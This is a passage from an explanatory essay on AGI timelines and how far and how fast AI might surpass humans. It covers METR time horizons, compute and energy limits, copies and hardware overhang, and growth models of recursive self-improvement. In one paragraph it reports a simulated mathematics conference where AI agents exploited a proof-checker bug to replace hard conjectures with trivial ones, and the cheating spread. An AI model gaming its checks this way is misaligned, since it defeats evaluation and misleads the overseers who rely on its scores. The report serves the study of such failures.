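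The choice of 80 percent success matters too. METR says the trends at 50 and 80 percent are very similar, and the table relies on this, but the horizons themselves are far apart. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50 percent horizon of about 12 hours and an 80 percent horizon of about one hour. If an AI had a constant chance of failing in each minute of work, its 50 percent horizon would be only about three times its 80 percent horizon. The larger gap suggests that many failures have little to do with a task's length and that the model can't do some kinds of task. METR's results for GPT-5 fit this explanation. On tasks close to its 50 percent horizon, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running such a model again, or giving it more time, won't help with the tasks it always fails.

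Many jobs also need a success rate above 80 percent. Taken literally, the curve through Opus 4.6's two horizons reaches 99 percent only for tasks of about ten seconds or less. That figure reflects the curve's shape more than any measurement, and METR doesn't report 99 percent horizons because it would need many more very short tasks. But it gives some idea of how far a three-hour horizon is from three hours of dependable work.

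### Work that is hard to score

The most serious doubt about the extrapolation is whether progress on METR's tasks carries over to ordinary work. The tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, and a computer can grade them. METR compares the horizon to what a new hire or freelancer could do without knowing the project. It also found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic checks score it. This weakness could plausibly last, because reinforcement learning requires quick feedback on whether an attempt succeeded, and nobody can tell quickly whether a business strategy or a research direction was good.

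METR began to test such work in November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks to the time-horizon measurements. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the results. Models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who considered none of them useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI got a similar result when Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on its own staff's work. None of the models, including the two at the top of the Capabilities Index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

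The technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) tried to measure the gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He used index scores to estimate METR horizons for recent models and compared them with data on the work that OpenAI and Google give to AI internally. At 80 percent success, the estimated METR horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's.

A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If AI improves as fast at real work as at METR's tasks, its performance on real work lags by 20 months when horizons double every four months, and by about three years when they double every seven. The gap therefore delays the dates but doesn't rule them out. The delay could be much longer if AI improves more slowly at real work, and Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than forecast between June and October. Four months of data from one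 company aren't enough to establish whether progress on real work is slower. METR has found similar rates of progress in other fields and on the messier tasks in its original collection, though from a lower starting point.

80,000 Hours also replies that judging a strategy is easier than devising one, so AI can grade attempts at ill-defined work and provide at least some of the missing feedback. It adds that people who pay for such work have noticed a change. In January 2026 Ken Griffin, who runs one of the world's largest hedge funds, said that AI's work was impressive for a few sentences and then "all garbage". In May he said that AI agents were doing in hours or days what had taken people with master's degrees and doctorates in finance weeks or months. This is one executive's impression, but the work he describes is much messier than METR's tasks.

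Even a model that passes METR's 2,000-hour mark wouldn't necessarily be AGI. 80,000 Hours expects that a model able to do month-long tasks on METR's measure might be about as productive as a human machine-learning engineer. One that could do year-long coding tasks could probably do messier office work lasting several days or weeks, which the article calls close to but not quite AGI. Improving one part of a job also has a limited effect on total output. If coding is half of a programmer's work and AI makes it ten times faster, their total output rises only 1.8-fold.

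### Why the years around 2030 matter

The extrapolation depends on the inputs continuing to grow, but they can't keep growing at present rates for much longer. 80,000 Hours argues that this makes the years from about 2028 to 2032 decisive.

Funding is the smallest obstacle to further scaling. Training models with a hundred times more computing power than those planned for 2028 would cost trillions of dollars, but the leading AI companies already have annualized revenue of about $100 billion. That revenue has more than tripled every year, and if this growth continues, it will reach $10 trillion around 2030.

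Chips are harder to get. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes all the leading AI chips. The supply of AI chips has grown much faster than total chip production because TSMC has been shifting capacity to them from phone chips, and they now take up about half of its most advanced capacity. Once that share has doubled, growth will depend on how fast TSMC can build factories. The factories need lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the kind TSMC needs. Even at maximum output, ASML might supply only enough machines for world chip production to grow by 20 percent a year from 2029. If chips also become 30 percent more efficient each year, the computing power available for AI would grow about 1.5-fold a year, compared with threefold or more now.

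Electricity could become a limit at about the same time. At current sales, AI chips will use at least 4 percent of US electricity by 2028, and another tenfold increase would bring that to 40 percent. Each algorithmic discovery also tends to make the next one harder, so steady progress needs an ever larger research workforce. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to 3,000 in early 2025. 80,000 Hours thinks such growth can continue until the end of the decade but will probably slow in the early 2030s, unless AI can do the researchers' work by then.

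Companies could overcome these limits if enough money were at stake. Electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so they could afford to pay two or three times as much for it. TSMC invested $150 billion in the past five years, which is small compared with trillions in revenue. The AI Futures Project expects growth in compute to slow gradually rather than stop suddenly.

Suppose that AGI needs some unknown amount of effective compute, and that each further order of magnitude is equally likely to be the one that suffices. The chance that AGI arrives in a given year then depends on how many orders of magnitude effective compute grows by that year. Twelvefold annual growth adds slightly more than one. If raw compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow only 1.5-fold a year, effective compute grows 2.25-fold, or about a third of an order of magnitude, and the chance of AGI arriving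 in any given year falls by two-thirds. Progress that used to take two years would take six, which fits 80,000 Hours' estimate of five to seven.

Applying that slowdown to time horizons spreads the dates out considerably. The following table assumes that the doubling time triples at the start of 2029. Its last column also accounts for Naam's 33-fold gap between METR's tasks and real work.

| Doubling time before and after 2029 | 2,000-hour METR task | 2,000 hours of real work |
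|---|---|---|
| Four months, then 12 | Mid-2031 | Mid-2036 |
| Seven months, then 21 | Mid-2038 | Early 2047 |

The slowdown widens the gap between the two dates for METR's task from little more than two years to seven, and the dates in the whole table span 16 years. If growth slows before AI reaches the target, small disagreements about the present rate of progress become large disagreements about the date. All four dates fall within the 2030 to 2050 window, though a sudden slowdown in 2029 is a simplification.

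In its own version of this argument, 80,000 Hours very roughly estimates a 40 percent chance of transformative AI within the next few years, a 30 percent chance that it comes later but before 2036, and a 30 percent chance of everything else, including a long wait. It says each figure could move by 25 points depending on the day. If the first period ends in 2029, the probability is about 12 points a year until then and five points a year from 2030 to 2035. The chance of arrival between 2030 and 2050 would be at least 30 percent, and up to 60 percent if all of the remaining 30 percent fell before 2050.

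### Learning on the job, and the multi-decade case

Dwarkesh Patel expects a later date because language models don't learn on the job as people do. A new employee is often not much use for the first few months and becomes valuable by learning from mistakes and getting to know the organisation. A language model's parameters stay fixed after training, so it starts each new job with the same abilities and whatever notes someone gives it. In a 2025 essay arguing that AGI isn't around the corner, Patel gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032. If he is right, a model could have a horizon of thousands of hours on METR's tasks and still be a poor replacement for an experienced colleague.

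80,000 Hours takes the objection seriously but thinks companies might get far enough without solving the problem. Models with more pretraining and a much larger working memory could read everything an employee would have picked up. Researchers are also working on models that keep learning, and every year or two a new method has appeared as an old one was reaching its limits. Patel now expects AI research done by AI to produce superintelligence by 2030, but he hasn't withdrawn the argument.

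*The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Ege Erdil's 2025 essay for Epoch AI, argues for a much longer wait. 80,000 Hours calls it probably the most influential argument against near-term AGI. Erdil accepts that AI has improved quickly but thinks people underestimate how many different abilities a job requires. In a podcast interview with Patel that April, he and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu argued that major new abilities, such as using language or reasoning through a problem, had each arrived after roughly another three orders of magnitude of training compute. An increase of that size takes five years if compute grows fourfold a year, but 17 years at the 1.5-fold growth that ASML's limits might allow. If AI still lacks two or three such abilities when growth slows, full automation could easily take until the 2040s or later.

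How many abilities AI still lacks is a matter of judgement, but recent progress has gone against the more pessimistic estimates, most clearly in coding agents. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher and programmer, said they didn't work and would need another decade. Two months later, after trying newer ones, he wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer". Davidson concluded from the METR findings on Anthropic that AI was already much better at research than he had realised. Erdil has changed his view less. In 2025 he expected the full automation of remote work around 2045, and his median for full automation is now 2040.

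## Ways a machine could exceed human intelligence many times over

An AI that only matched one person would still have advantages that grow with computing power. Genewein and colleagues say most of these come from AI being software, which its owner can move to a faster computer and copy exactly, including everything it remembers. A machine "a thousand times smarter" than a person might think a thousand times faster, run as a thousand copies, pool what the copies learn, or have better thoughts. Speed, the number of copies, and the amount of experience they share are easy to measure, but nobody knows how to measure the quality of thought.

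### Speed

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates that humans think at about 380 words a minute, or roughly eight tokens a second. AI models already write faster. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) assumes that users expect at least 35 tokens a second, about four times the human rate. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of AI progress, describes a leading company running its AIs at 500 words a second by the end of 2027. That is nearly 80 times human speed by Epoch AI's estimate and 50 times by the scenario's own.

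Faster thinking doesn't speed up research by the same factor, because researchers still have to wait for experiments. Yudkowsky estimated the effect in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by MIRI, the research institute he co-founded. He guessed that AI researchers whose brains ran 1,000 times faster might make progress 50 times faster, while ordinary researchers given computers 1,000 times as fast would make progress at most five times faster.

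Running copies of a model faster also means running fewer of them. Chips have to read the model from memory each time they produce a token, but one reading can serve hundreds of conversations at once. In one of Epoch AI's examples, a rack of 72 chips does the most work when it serves about 870 users at once. A company that wants much faster copies has to run fewer on each rack, and the rack then does less work in total.

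### Copies that share what they learn

In the Future of Life Institute interview, Sandberg imagined someone with a frivolous lawsuit starting 1,000 AI lawyers in the cloud to give second opinions, and another 100 to choose the best ones. No client could assemble and disband a team of human lawyers that large in an afternoon.

But a thousand copies are not a thousand times as capable as one. Sandberg's blog post *Why early singularities are softer* (2010) argues that 10,000 people working on a problem for one year probably can't beat 1,000 people working on it for ten. Some steps can't begin until others have finished. Yudkowsky gives the example of a chess game that Garry Kasparov won against thousands of people, who coordinated their moves in an online forum under the guidance of four chess masters. He thinks the crowd did badly partly because speech is a slow way to connect brains.

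AIs can exchange information much faster than humans can. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive could talk to every employee, in a fairly literal sense, reducing the need for layers of management. They leave open how much a group of identical AIs gains beyond working in parallel. Human organisations also benefit from having members who know different things.

Copies of one model can also pool their experience directly. Each copy works out how the model's parameters should change based on what it has just seen, and the developers apply the average of those changes to every copy. People have to put what they know into words first, and often can't. On his blog Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith describes the German company Zeiss, which makes mirrors for chipmaking machines that are so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre high.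 No single employee could explain how Zeiss does it, because the skill consists of many small tricks spread across the workforce. Smith thinks AI could learn such tricks from recordings and sensors, and that lagging companies could then catch up much faster.

Today's models benefit less from this than they could, because copies at work can share notes but learn nothing permanent from one another until the company trains the next model. Genewein and colleagues add that observing another agent's experience is sometimes not enough to learn how to act.

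### Quality of thought

Some problems may require better thinking, not just more of it. A thousand chimpanzees wouldn't build a rocket, however fast they thought. Yudkowsky illustrates a large gap in ability by imagining someone in 1517 studying the design of an air conditioner. They couldn't tell that it would cool a house, because they wouldn't know how the temperature of a gas depends on its pressure. A machine with a comparable lead over us would find solutions we couldn't recognise until we saw them work.

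But people in 1517 had the same brains as people today. They lacked the knowledge that ordinary minds have accumulated in the five centuries since. The example suggests that enough human-level thinking can produce results that look like a higher quality of thought.

Genewein and colleagues also find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level AIs, each running orders of magnitude faster than a person, would together count as a superintelligence. By their definition, a superintelligence must outperform a group of roughly 50,000 experts working for ten years, who would put in 500,000 years of work. A million copies of a human-level AI, thinking at human speed day and night, would work the same number of hours in about six weeks. But the comparison only holds for problems that many workers can divide up. If a problem depends on a long chain of ideas, each building on the last, a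 million copies may solve it hardly any sooner than a hundred.

### The software-limited singularity

How suddenly these advantages appear depends on how much spare computing power is available when somebody builds the first AGI. Shulman and Sandberg examined this in their 2010 paper, and Sandberg summarised the argument in a blog post.

Suppose researchers already know how to build AGI and lack only a big enough computer. The first AGI will then take up about the most powerful computer its developers can afford. They will have little capacity left to run more copies, so AI's total ability will at first grow only as fast as the supply of hardware.

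If the hardware for AGI is ready before the software, computers will keep improving in the meantime. By the time researchers develop the software, they will have far more hardware than one AGI needs, a surplus known as a hardware overhang. They can then immediately run many copies, or run a few very fast. For example, if the software arrives ten years after the hardware is ready, and computing power per dollar grows 50% a year, a budget that would have paid for one copy at the start of that decade will pay for 58 at the end.

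Sandberg concluded that an early singularity would probably be gradual and a late one abrupt, and that it was hard to argue coherently for a late, smooth one. He considered an abrupt singularity more dangerous, because societies would be unprepared and developers would have little time to make the AI safe. In 2010 he saw signs that software was the bottleneck. Hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science 20-fold, but AI had not improved as radically. Salamon (2011) argued that progress after human-level AI could be fairly rapid because of a possible overhang.

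The situation in 2026 looks more like the hardware case. Companies have improved AI largely by buying more computing power, and they have no large stock of idle chips that the right program could use. In May, Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, and the capacity to produce them only 3.4-fold.

Sandberg described the hardware case, but better software could also get much more out of existing chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes how AI researchers might find such improvements so quickly that progress would accelerate without any new hardware. The main objection, which Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines, is that finding better algorithms takes large experiments, which need more chips.

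The other difference is that Sandberg's summary considers only the hardware needed to run an AI. Training a modern model takes far more computing than running it, so a company that can train an AGI can also run a huge number of copies. Some overhang is therefore likely even when chips are scarce. The change may still be less abrupt than you would expect from the number of copies, because the same chips will already have been running slightly weaker AIs that could do much of the work.

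### How many copies one training run could leave behind

A simple calculation gives an idea of the size of this overhang. It rests on four assumptions:

- Training the AGI takes 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP and lasts 100 days.
- Producing one token takes 2 × 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP, which corresponds to a model that uses a trillion parameters for each token.
- A person thinks at five tokens a second.
- The chips perform as many operations per second when they run the model as when they train it.

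A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the chips perform about 1.2 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP per second. At 2 × 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP per token, they can process 58 million tokens a second, enough to run roughly 12 million copies at human speed.

Other estimates vary widely. *Counting AGIs* quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who expected perhaps 100 million "human-equivalents" once AGI exists. *AI 2027* forecasts about a million copies running on 6 percent of one company's computing power, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 7 million workers on tasks GPT-5 could already do, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to 300 million.

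The real number of copies in the example would probably be well below 12 million. Chips that generate text spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, and Epoch AI assumes they reach only 5 to 30 percent of their maximum speed. If they reached 40 percent during training, this difference alone would cut the count to between 1.4 and 9 million. Long projects would lower it further, because the model has to keep more material in memory. Epoch AI estimated that the world's stock of Nvidia's Blackwell chips could produce 20 billion tokens a second when each request contains 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million when it contains 128,000.

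The calculation also assumes that an hour of human thought takes 18,000 tokens, but GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to a million on tasks that take people an hour. At that rate, the 12 million copies would do the work of 210,000 to 2.1 million people. Accounting for slower chips as well lowers the range to between 26,000 and 1.6 million.

Even 26,000 AIs would be a large research staff. Epoch AI puts the combined workforce of the leading AI companies at around 10,000, and AIs can work 168 hours a week instead of 40. But the company would also need chips to serve customers and run experiments.

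The most doubtful assumption is the size of the model. Generating five tokens a second at 2 × 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP each takes 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP per second, the bottom of Carlsmith's plausible range for the brain. If an AGI needs 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second, his central estimate, the same chips can run only about 120,000 copies, before the other corrections.

### DeepMind's four routes to superintelligence

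Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to superintelligence, which developers could follow at the same time. One is scaling, which means using more computing power, bigger models and more data. It is the only route with a long enough record to extrapolate. Another is a change of paradigm, such as a new kind of model that learns from far less data. Such breakthroughs are almost impossible to forecast.

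Superintelligence could also emerge from groups of AGIs, organised as an automated company or trading in a market. The remaining route is recursive self-improvement. AIs might improve their own code and chips, or produce knowledge and training data for their successors. They might also specialise, work more efficiently, and use the resources this frees to support more AIs and further specialisation. Human genes change slowly, so people have recently become more capable mainly through culture and the division of labour, but AIs could also improve their basic design quickly.

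The paper lists seven obstacles and possible ways around each.

| Obstacle | How it could slow progress | What could offset it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | High-quality text runs out, perhaps this decade | Simulations and data that AIs generate |
| Money and resources | Investment, chips and energy can't grow fast enough | Income from AI and more efficient systems |
| Limits of neural networks | Present methods can't reach AGI | New methods, which AI may help to find |
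| Harder research | Each advance takes more effort than the last | Large numbers of AI researchers |
| Abstraction | AIs trained on human concepts can't form new ones | Learning from raw data, or large groups of AIs |
| Evaluation | Nobody can measure general ability far above human level | AI that helps to write and grade tests |
| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents or public opposition lead to restrictions | Competition between companies and countries |

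Genewein and colleagues think the growing difficulty of research may be only a minor obstacle. Keeping computer chips improving at their historical rate now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers for the same money after little more than a year. But the extra researchers would supply only the thinking part of research, and they may also want 18 times as many experiments.

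To illustrate the abstraction problem, they imagine a modern AI model trained only on texts written before Newton, and they think it very unlikely that the model would work out general relativity. But no person from that period could have done so either, and physicists needed more than two centuries of new mathematics and experiments to develop the theory. The thought experiment supports the idea that discovery takes time and observation more than the idea that machines are worse at it than people.

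The evaluation problem is a more direct threat to recursive self-improvement, because developers can't select better AIs if they can't tell which ones are better. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated mathematics conference in which AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent discovered that a bug in the proof checker let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread to others. Several agents protested and eventually staged a boycott, but they couldn't stop the cheating. In an automated research programme, each generation of AI could similarly score higher on the tests without becoming more capable.

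### Physical limits

Sandberg asked members of a mailing list what would most limit how fast intelligence can amplify itself. According to IEET's *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, his candidates were economic growth, investment, gathering empirical information, software complexity, hardware, bandwidth and speed-of-light delays. Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel say in the article that they can refute the case against an intelligence explosion by going through his list.

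Sandberg still takes several of these limits seriously. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he pointed out that a new data centre takes a few years to build, because its owners have to raise money, get the plans approved, lay foundations, install servers shipped from Taiwan or elsewhere, and test everything. A very intelligent customer couldn't make the ship sail faster. It might invent a cargo zeppelin, but would then have to test it and get approval from the aviation authorities.

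Such delays limit hardware growth much more than software improvement on existing chips. They matter for the most extreme forecasts, in which growth heads towards infinity at a definite date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that this can't happen unless each round of improvement soon takes almost no time.

Energy use sets another limit. Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat, which currently has very little effect on the climate. Sandberg estimates that if people used 100 times as much energy, the heat alone would warm the Earth by about one degree, even without fossil fuels. He expects data centres to move into orbit eventually, which would avoid this warming but make cooling difficult, because heat can only escape as radiation in a vacuum. A surface radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so halving the temperature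 reduces the heat radiated to one-sixteenth. Chips need to stay fairly cool, so they would need very large radiators.

None of this implies that the limit of intelligence is near human level. A one-gigawatt data centre uses as much power as 50 million human brains at 20 watts each. If machines ever became as energy-efficient as brains, today's electricity supply could run an enormous number of them.

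Genewein and colleagues also list limits that come from physics, mathematics and the need to run real experiments. No machine can send a signal faster than light or predict the weather perfectly from imperfect measurements. They warn that we can rarely infer from such limits what a superintelligence could do in practice. For example, no computer can play perfect chess, yet programs play far better than people.

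### Chollet's case for diminishing returns

François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of machine intelligence, argues that greater intelligence brings much less extra power than people imagine. In a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, he observed that exceptionally clever people don't gain exceptional control over the world. He also argued, in a passage that Mind Matters (2018) quotes, that none of the billions of human brains so far has designed an intelligence greater than its own. In his view, civilisation as a whole does that kind of work, over long periods, with the help of books, computers and institutions.

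In AI Podcast's *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, Chollet said that recursive self-improvement is real, but that improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck. He argues that science already works this way, with tools and methods that keep getting better but progress that has been roughly linear.

Yudkowsky replied that we can learn little about what is possible from differences between people, because all human brains share nearly the same design. The cleverest chimpanzee can't build a rocket, but humans, who are also primates, can. Nobody, however gifted, could have rediscovered Go strategy alone and then beaten the world's best players. The program AlphaGo Zero did this in three days by playing against itself.

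Chollet's point about civilisation is also much weaker if a company can run hundreds of thousands of copies. Those copies would have books, computers and one another, so they would resemble a research community more than a lone genius. They would still need time for experiments, so that part of Chollet's argument still holds.

On linear progress, Yudkowsky objected that the world economy has grown exponentially because people find ways around bottlenecks. He largely agreed that science hasn't accelerated recently, and blamed bad institutions. Economic growth does refute the claim that no complex system can keep growing exponentially, but a few percent a year is far slower than an intelligence explosion. The philosopher David Thorstad similarly argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022) that the idea of machines quickly becoming orders of magnitude more intelligent than people depends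 on implausible assumptions about growth.

In March 2026 Chollet made a different argument, which Noahpinion quotes. He described intelligence as a "conversion ratio" with an upper bound, and compared improving it to "making the ball rounder" rather than building a taller tower. Once a ball is nearly round, further polishing changes little. He acknowledged that machines also have more speed and memory, but thinks people can get most of those benefits from external tools.

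An upper bound has good theoretical support. Genewein and colleagues discuss AIXI, an idealised agent that learns from experience as efficiently as any agent can, averaged over all computable environments. Nobody can build AIXI because no computer could carry out its calculations. But the existence of a bound doesn't show that people are close to it, and Chollet himself says that individuals haven't quite reached it.

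The growth claim can also be true even if Chollet is right about the bound, because he is discussing how efficiently a mind learns and the claim is about what machines can do. Current models learn much less efficiently than people and make up for it with far more experience. A machine that learned exactly as efficiently as a person, but had a thousand times the experience and never forgot any, would be far more capable than a person, though no more intelligent in Chollet's sense.

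How far a machine could surpass people probably depends on the task. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Smith also quotes, think that chance makes many events unpredictable and that trained people already forecast them about as well as possible. They predict, for example, that AI won't meaningfully outperform such people at forecasting elections. Mathematics doesn't involve chance in this way, and AI has recently solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. Smith suspects that other fields, perhaps including economics and the physics of turbulence, contain patterns that are too complicated for any person to grasp but that a machine could learn with enough data. If so, people are much further from the limit of what is possible in those fields than their own experience suggests.

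## Mathematical models of AI that improves AI

Even if machines could far surpass people, they might take decades to do it. Philosophers and economists have tried to close this gap in Good's argument by modelling how research speeds up or slows down once AI does it.

### Bostrom's ratio and Chalmers's premise

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom writes the speed of improvement as a fraction:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

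Optimisation power is the amount of skilled design effort put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first, people supply most of the effort. After the point Bostrom calls the crossover, the system supplies most of it, and each improvement adds to the effort behind the next. If recalcitrance stays constant and effort rises in proportion to the system's intelligence, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises faster than effort, progress slows, even if the system is already highly intelligent.

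Bostrom thought a takeoff would probably be explosive. But neither of his quantities has a unit, so nobody can measure them and check.

The philosopher David Chalmers made the same idea a premise in 2010, assuming that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent machines. If people can build a machine 10 percent more intelligent than themselves, that machine can build one 10 percent more intelligent again, and after 73 such steps the gain is a thousandfold. Chalmers recognised that returns might diminish instead. If the gains halved at each step, from 10 percent to 5 percent to 2.5 percent and so on, every machine would be more intelligent than its designer, but none would exceed human intelligence by more than about 21 percent. The premise also doesn't specify how long each step takes, so it doesn't establish how fast intelligence would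 grow.

### The growth model

Economists have a model whose quantities are easier to measure. Charles Jones built it in 1995 to describe research in the whole economy, and, as Ord explains, several recent models of self-improving AI start from it. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much AI work a given set of chips can do, and let L be the research effort that goes into improving it. Then:

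growth rate of A ∝ L<sup>λ</sup> × A<sup>−β</sup>

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for researchers duplicating work or getting in one another's way. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 41 percent. The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder discoveries become as the easy ones run out. If β is 0.5, the same number of researchers make progress 29 percent more slowly once the software is twice as efficient.

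With human researchers, L grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AIs do all the research, L depends on A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Substituting A for L makes the growth rate proportional to A<sup>λ−β</sup>. Progress speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if λ is smaller.

Researchers usually express the returns to research effort as r = λ/β, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress on fixed hardware speeds up if r is above 1.

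An r above 1 doesn't guarantee a fast takeoff, though. Ten doublings multiply efficiency by about a thousand. Let T be the time the first doubling takes, and set β at 0.5. Each later doubling takes 2<sup>β−λ</sup> times as long as the one before it, which gives:

| λ | r | Change from one doubling to the next | Length of the tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 7% longer | 1.9T | 13.9T |
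| 0.6 | 1.2 | 7% shorter | 0.54T | 7.5T |
| 1 | 2 | 29% shorter | 0.04T | 3.3T |

If r is 1, the ten doublings take 10T. An r of 1.2 counts as an intelligence explosion, and the equation reaches infinity after about 15T. But if the first doubling takes a year, the thousandfold gain takes seven and a half years, which is hardly a fast takeoff. Even if r is 2, it takes more than three years.

T matters at least as much as r. If the first doubling takes only a month, the thousandfold gain arrives within 14 months even when progress is slowing down, far sooner than when r is 2 and the first doubling takes a year. The length of a takeoff can therefore depend mostly on factors other than whether r is above or below 1.

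The same r can also produce different speeds, because acceleration depends on the difference between λ and β rather than on their ratio. When λ is 0.2 and β is 0.1, r is 2, but the ten doublings take 7.5T, the same as in the table's middle row.

### Estimates of r

To estimate r, researchers compare how fast software in some field has improved with how fast the effort behind it has grown. Effort is harder to measure, since few companies publish how many people worked on what. Ege Erdil and two colleagues estimated r for several kinds of software in 2024 and got values both above and below 1. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, conclude from that work that an r above 1 is possible but the evidence is imperfect and mixed.

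Davidson's 2023 model used an r of about 1.25 for software. It also included growing investment, better chips, and AI that takes over research tasks gradually instead of all at once. Davidson gave a 50 percent chance that AI would take less than three years to go from being able to do a fifth of the economy's cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them, and a 25 percent chance that it would take less than one year. Takeoff, as usually defined, begins only at the end of that period. He thought that getting from there to superintelligence would probably take less than a year.

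Daniel Eth and Davidson then looked at software alone in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Their case for an explosion on existing chips assumes an AI that can run the whole development cycle, from choosing research questions and designing experiments to testing the finished system. It also depends on the feedback from such an AI outweighing diminishing returns.

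Davidson and Tom Houlden turned this into a forecast later in 2025 by repeatedly drawing random values for three uncertain inputs. The first was how many times faster research becomes when AI first automates it fully, which they put between 2 and 32. The second was r, which they put between 0.4 and 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. The third was how far software can improve before it reaches its limits, and r falls as software approaches them. They estimated a chance of about 60 percent that full automation would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about 20 percent that it would compress more than ten years into less than one.

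Three years of progress at recent rates is roughly a thousandfold gain in effective compute, so this forecast is one of the few that directly address the growth claim. The result depends in large part on the initial speed-up. Software efficiency has recently doubled every seven or eight months. If automation makes research eight times faster, the middle of the range, the first doubling takes about a month, and even the case in the table's middle row then fits within a year.

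All three inputs rest heavily on judgement. The figure for the limits comes largely from Davidson's interviews about how much more efficient than the brain AI could become, and he calls those estimates especially speculative. The range for r runs from a value at which progress quickly fizzles out to one at which it explodes. A forecast of 60 percent is a fair summary of that uncertainty, but a reader who trusts a narrower range could reasonably arrive at 20 or 90 percent.

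### AI 2027 and the AI Futures Project's model

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by Kokotajlo, Lifland and others, used a simpler calculation to forecast when superintelligence would arrive. They estimated how long people alone would need to get from one milestone to the next, and divided by how much AI would be speeding up research at that stage. For example, they thought people would need about four years to get from an AI that replaces all of a company's programmers to one that replaces its researchers too. They assumed that AI makes research five times faster at the start of that period and 25 times faster at the end, which cuts the four years to about five months. In the scenario, the speed-up keeps rising, to 250 times and then 2,000 times, so even work that would take people most of a century takes a few months.

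The result depends almost entirely on those multipliers, which were informed guesses. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the calculation with a single model of both timelines and takeoff. In this model AI first automates coding and then research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run. Coding work and chips together determine how many experiments a company can run, and taste determines how much it learns from each. Better taste lets a company learn more with the same chips, so in this model an intelligence explosion can continue for some time even when computing power is scarce.

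The new model put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one. A large part of the change came from a lower estimate of how much AI will speed up research before then.

One of the model's 33 parameters describes whether each doubling of METR's time horizon is easier than the one before. Thomas Kwa, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), points out that changing this parameter alone can move the automated coder from 2028 to 2049, a range that covers nearly all of the 2030 to 2050 window. Kwa built a model with eight parameters instead, arguing that complicated models are harder to understand and easier to fit to the past by accident. His model predicts that AI will do 99 percent of AI research in about 2032. Lifland's median for the automated coder was mid-2032 at the time, so the extra 25 parameters made little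 difference to the central date, though the two milestones aren't the same.

The dates have since moved earlier again. By November 2026, Lifland and his colleagues all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, close to the date in the original scenario. Their forecasts moved several years later and then most of the way back within about twelve months, so the dates depend much more on the latest evidence about AI than on the equations. Sarma and colleagues want people outside the forecasting groups to challenge the assumptions of such models, as happens with climate models, and to compare the models' predictions with events as they happen.

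### Whether experiments hold research back

The growth model has a single quantity for research effort, but AI research needs both thinking and experiments, and experiments take chips. If software efficiency rises a thousandfold on fixed hardware, a company gets a thousand times as much thinking but no more chips for testing the ideas it produces. Much of the disagreement about whether software alone could drive an intelligence explosion is about how much the fixed supply of chips would slow research.

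Whitfill and Wu use a standard production function to describe it:

F = (γK<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup> + (1−γ)L<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup>)<sup>σ/(σ−1)</sup>

Here L is only the thinking, K is the computing power available for experiments, F is the research effort they produce together, and γ (gamma) is the weight of computing. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), describes how easily one can replace the other. If σ is above 1 they are substitutes, and if it is below 1 they are complements, like cooks and ovens in a bakery. Suppose thinking increases a thousandfold, computing stays fixed, and both have equal weight:

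| σ | Relationship | Research effort multiplies by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Complements | 2 |
| 1 | Borderline | 32 |
| 2 | Substitutes | 266 |

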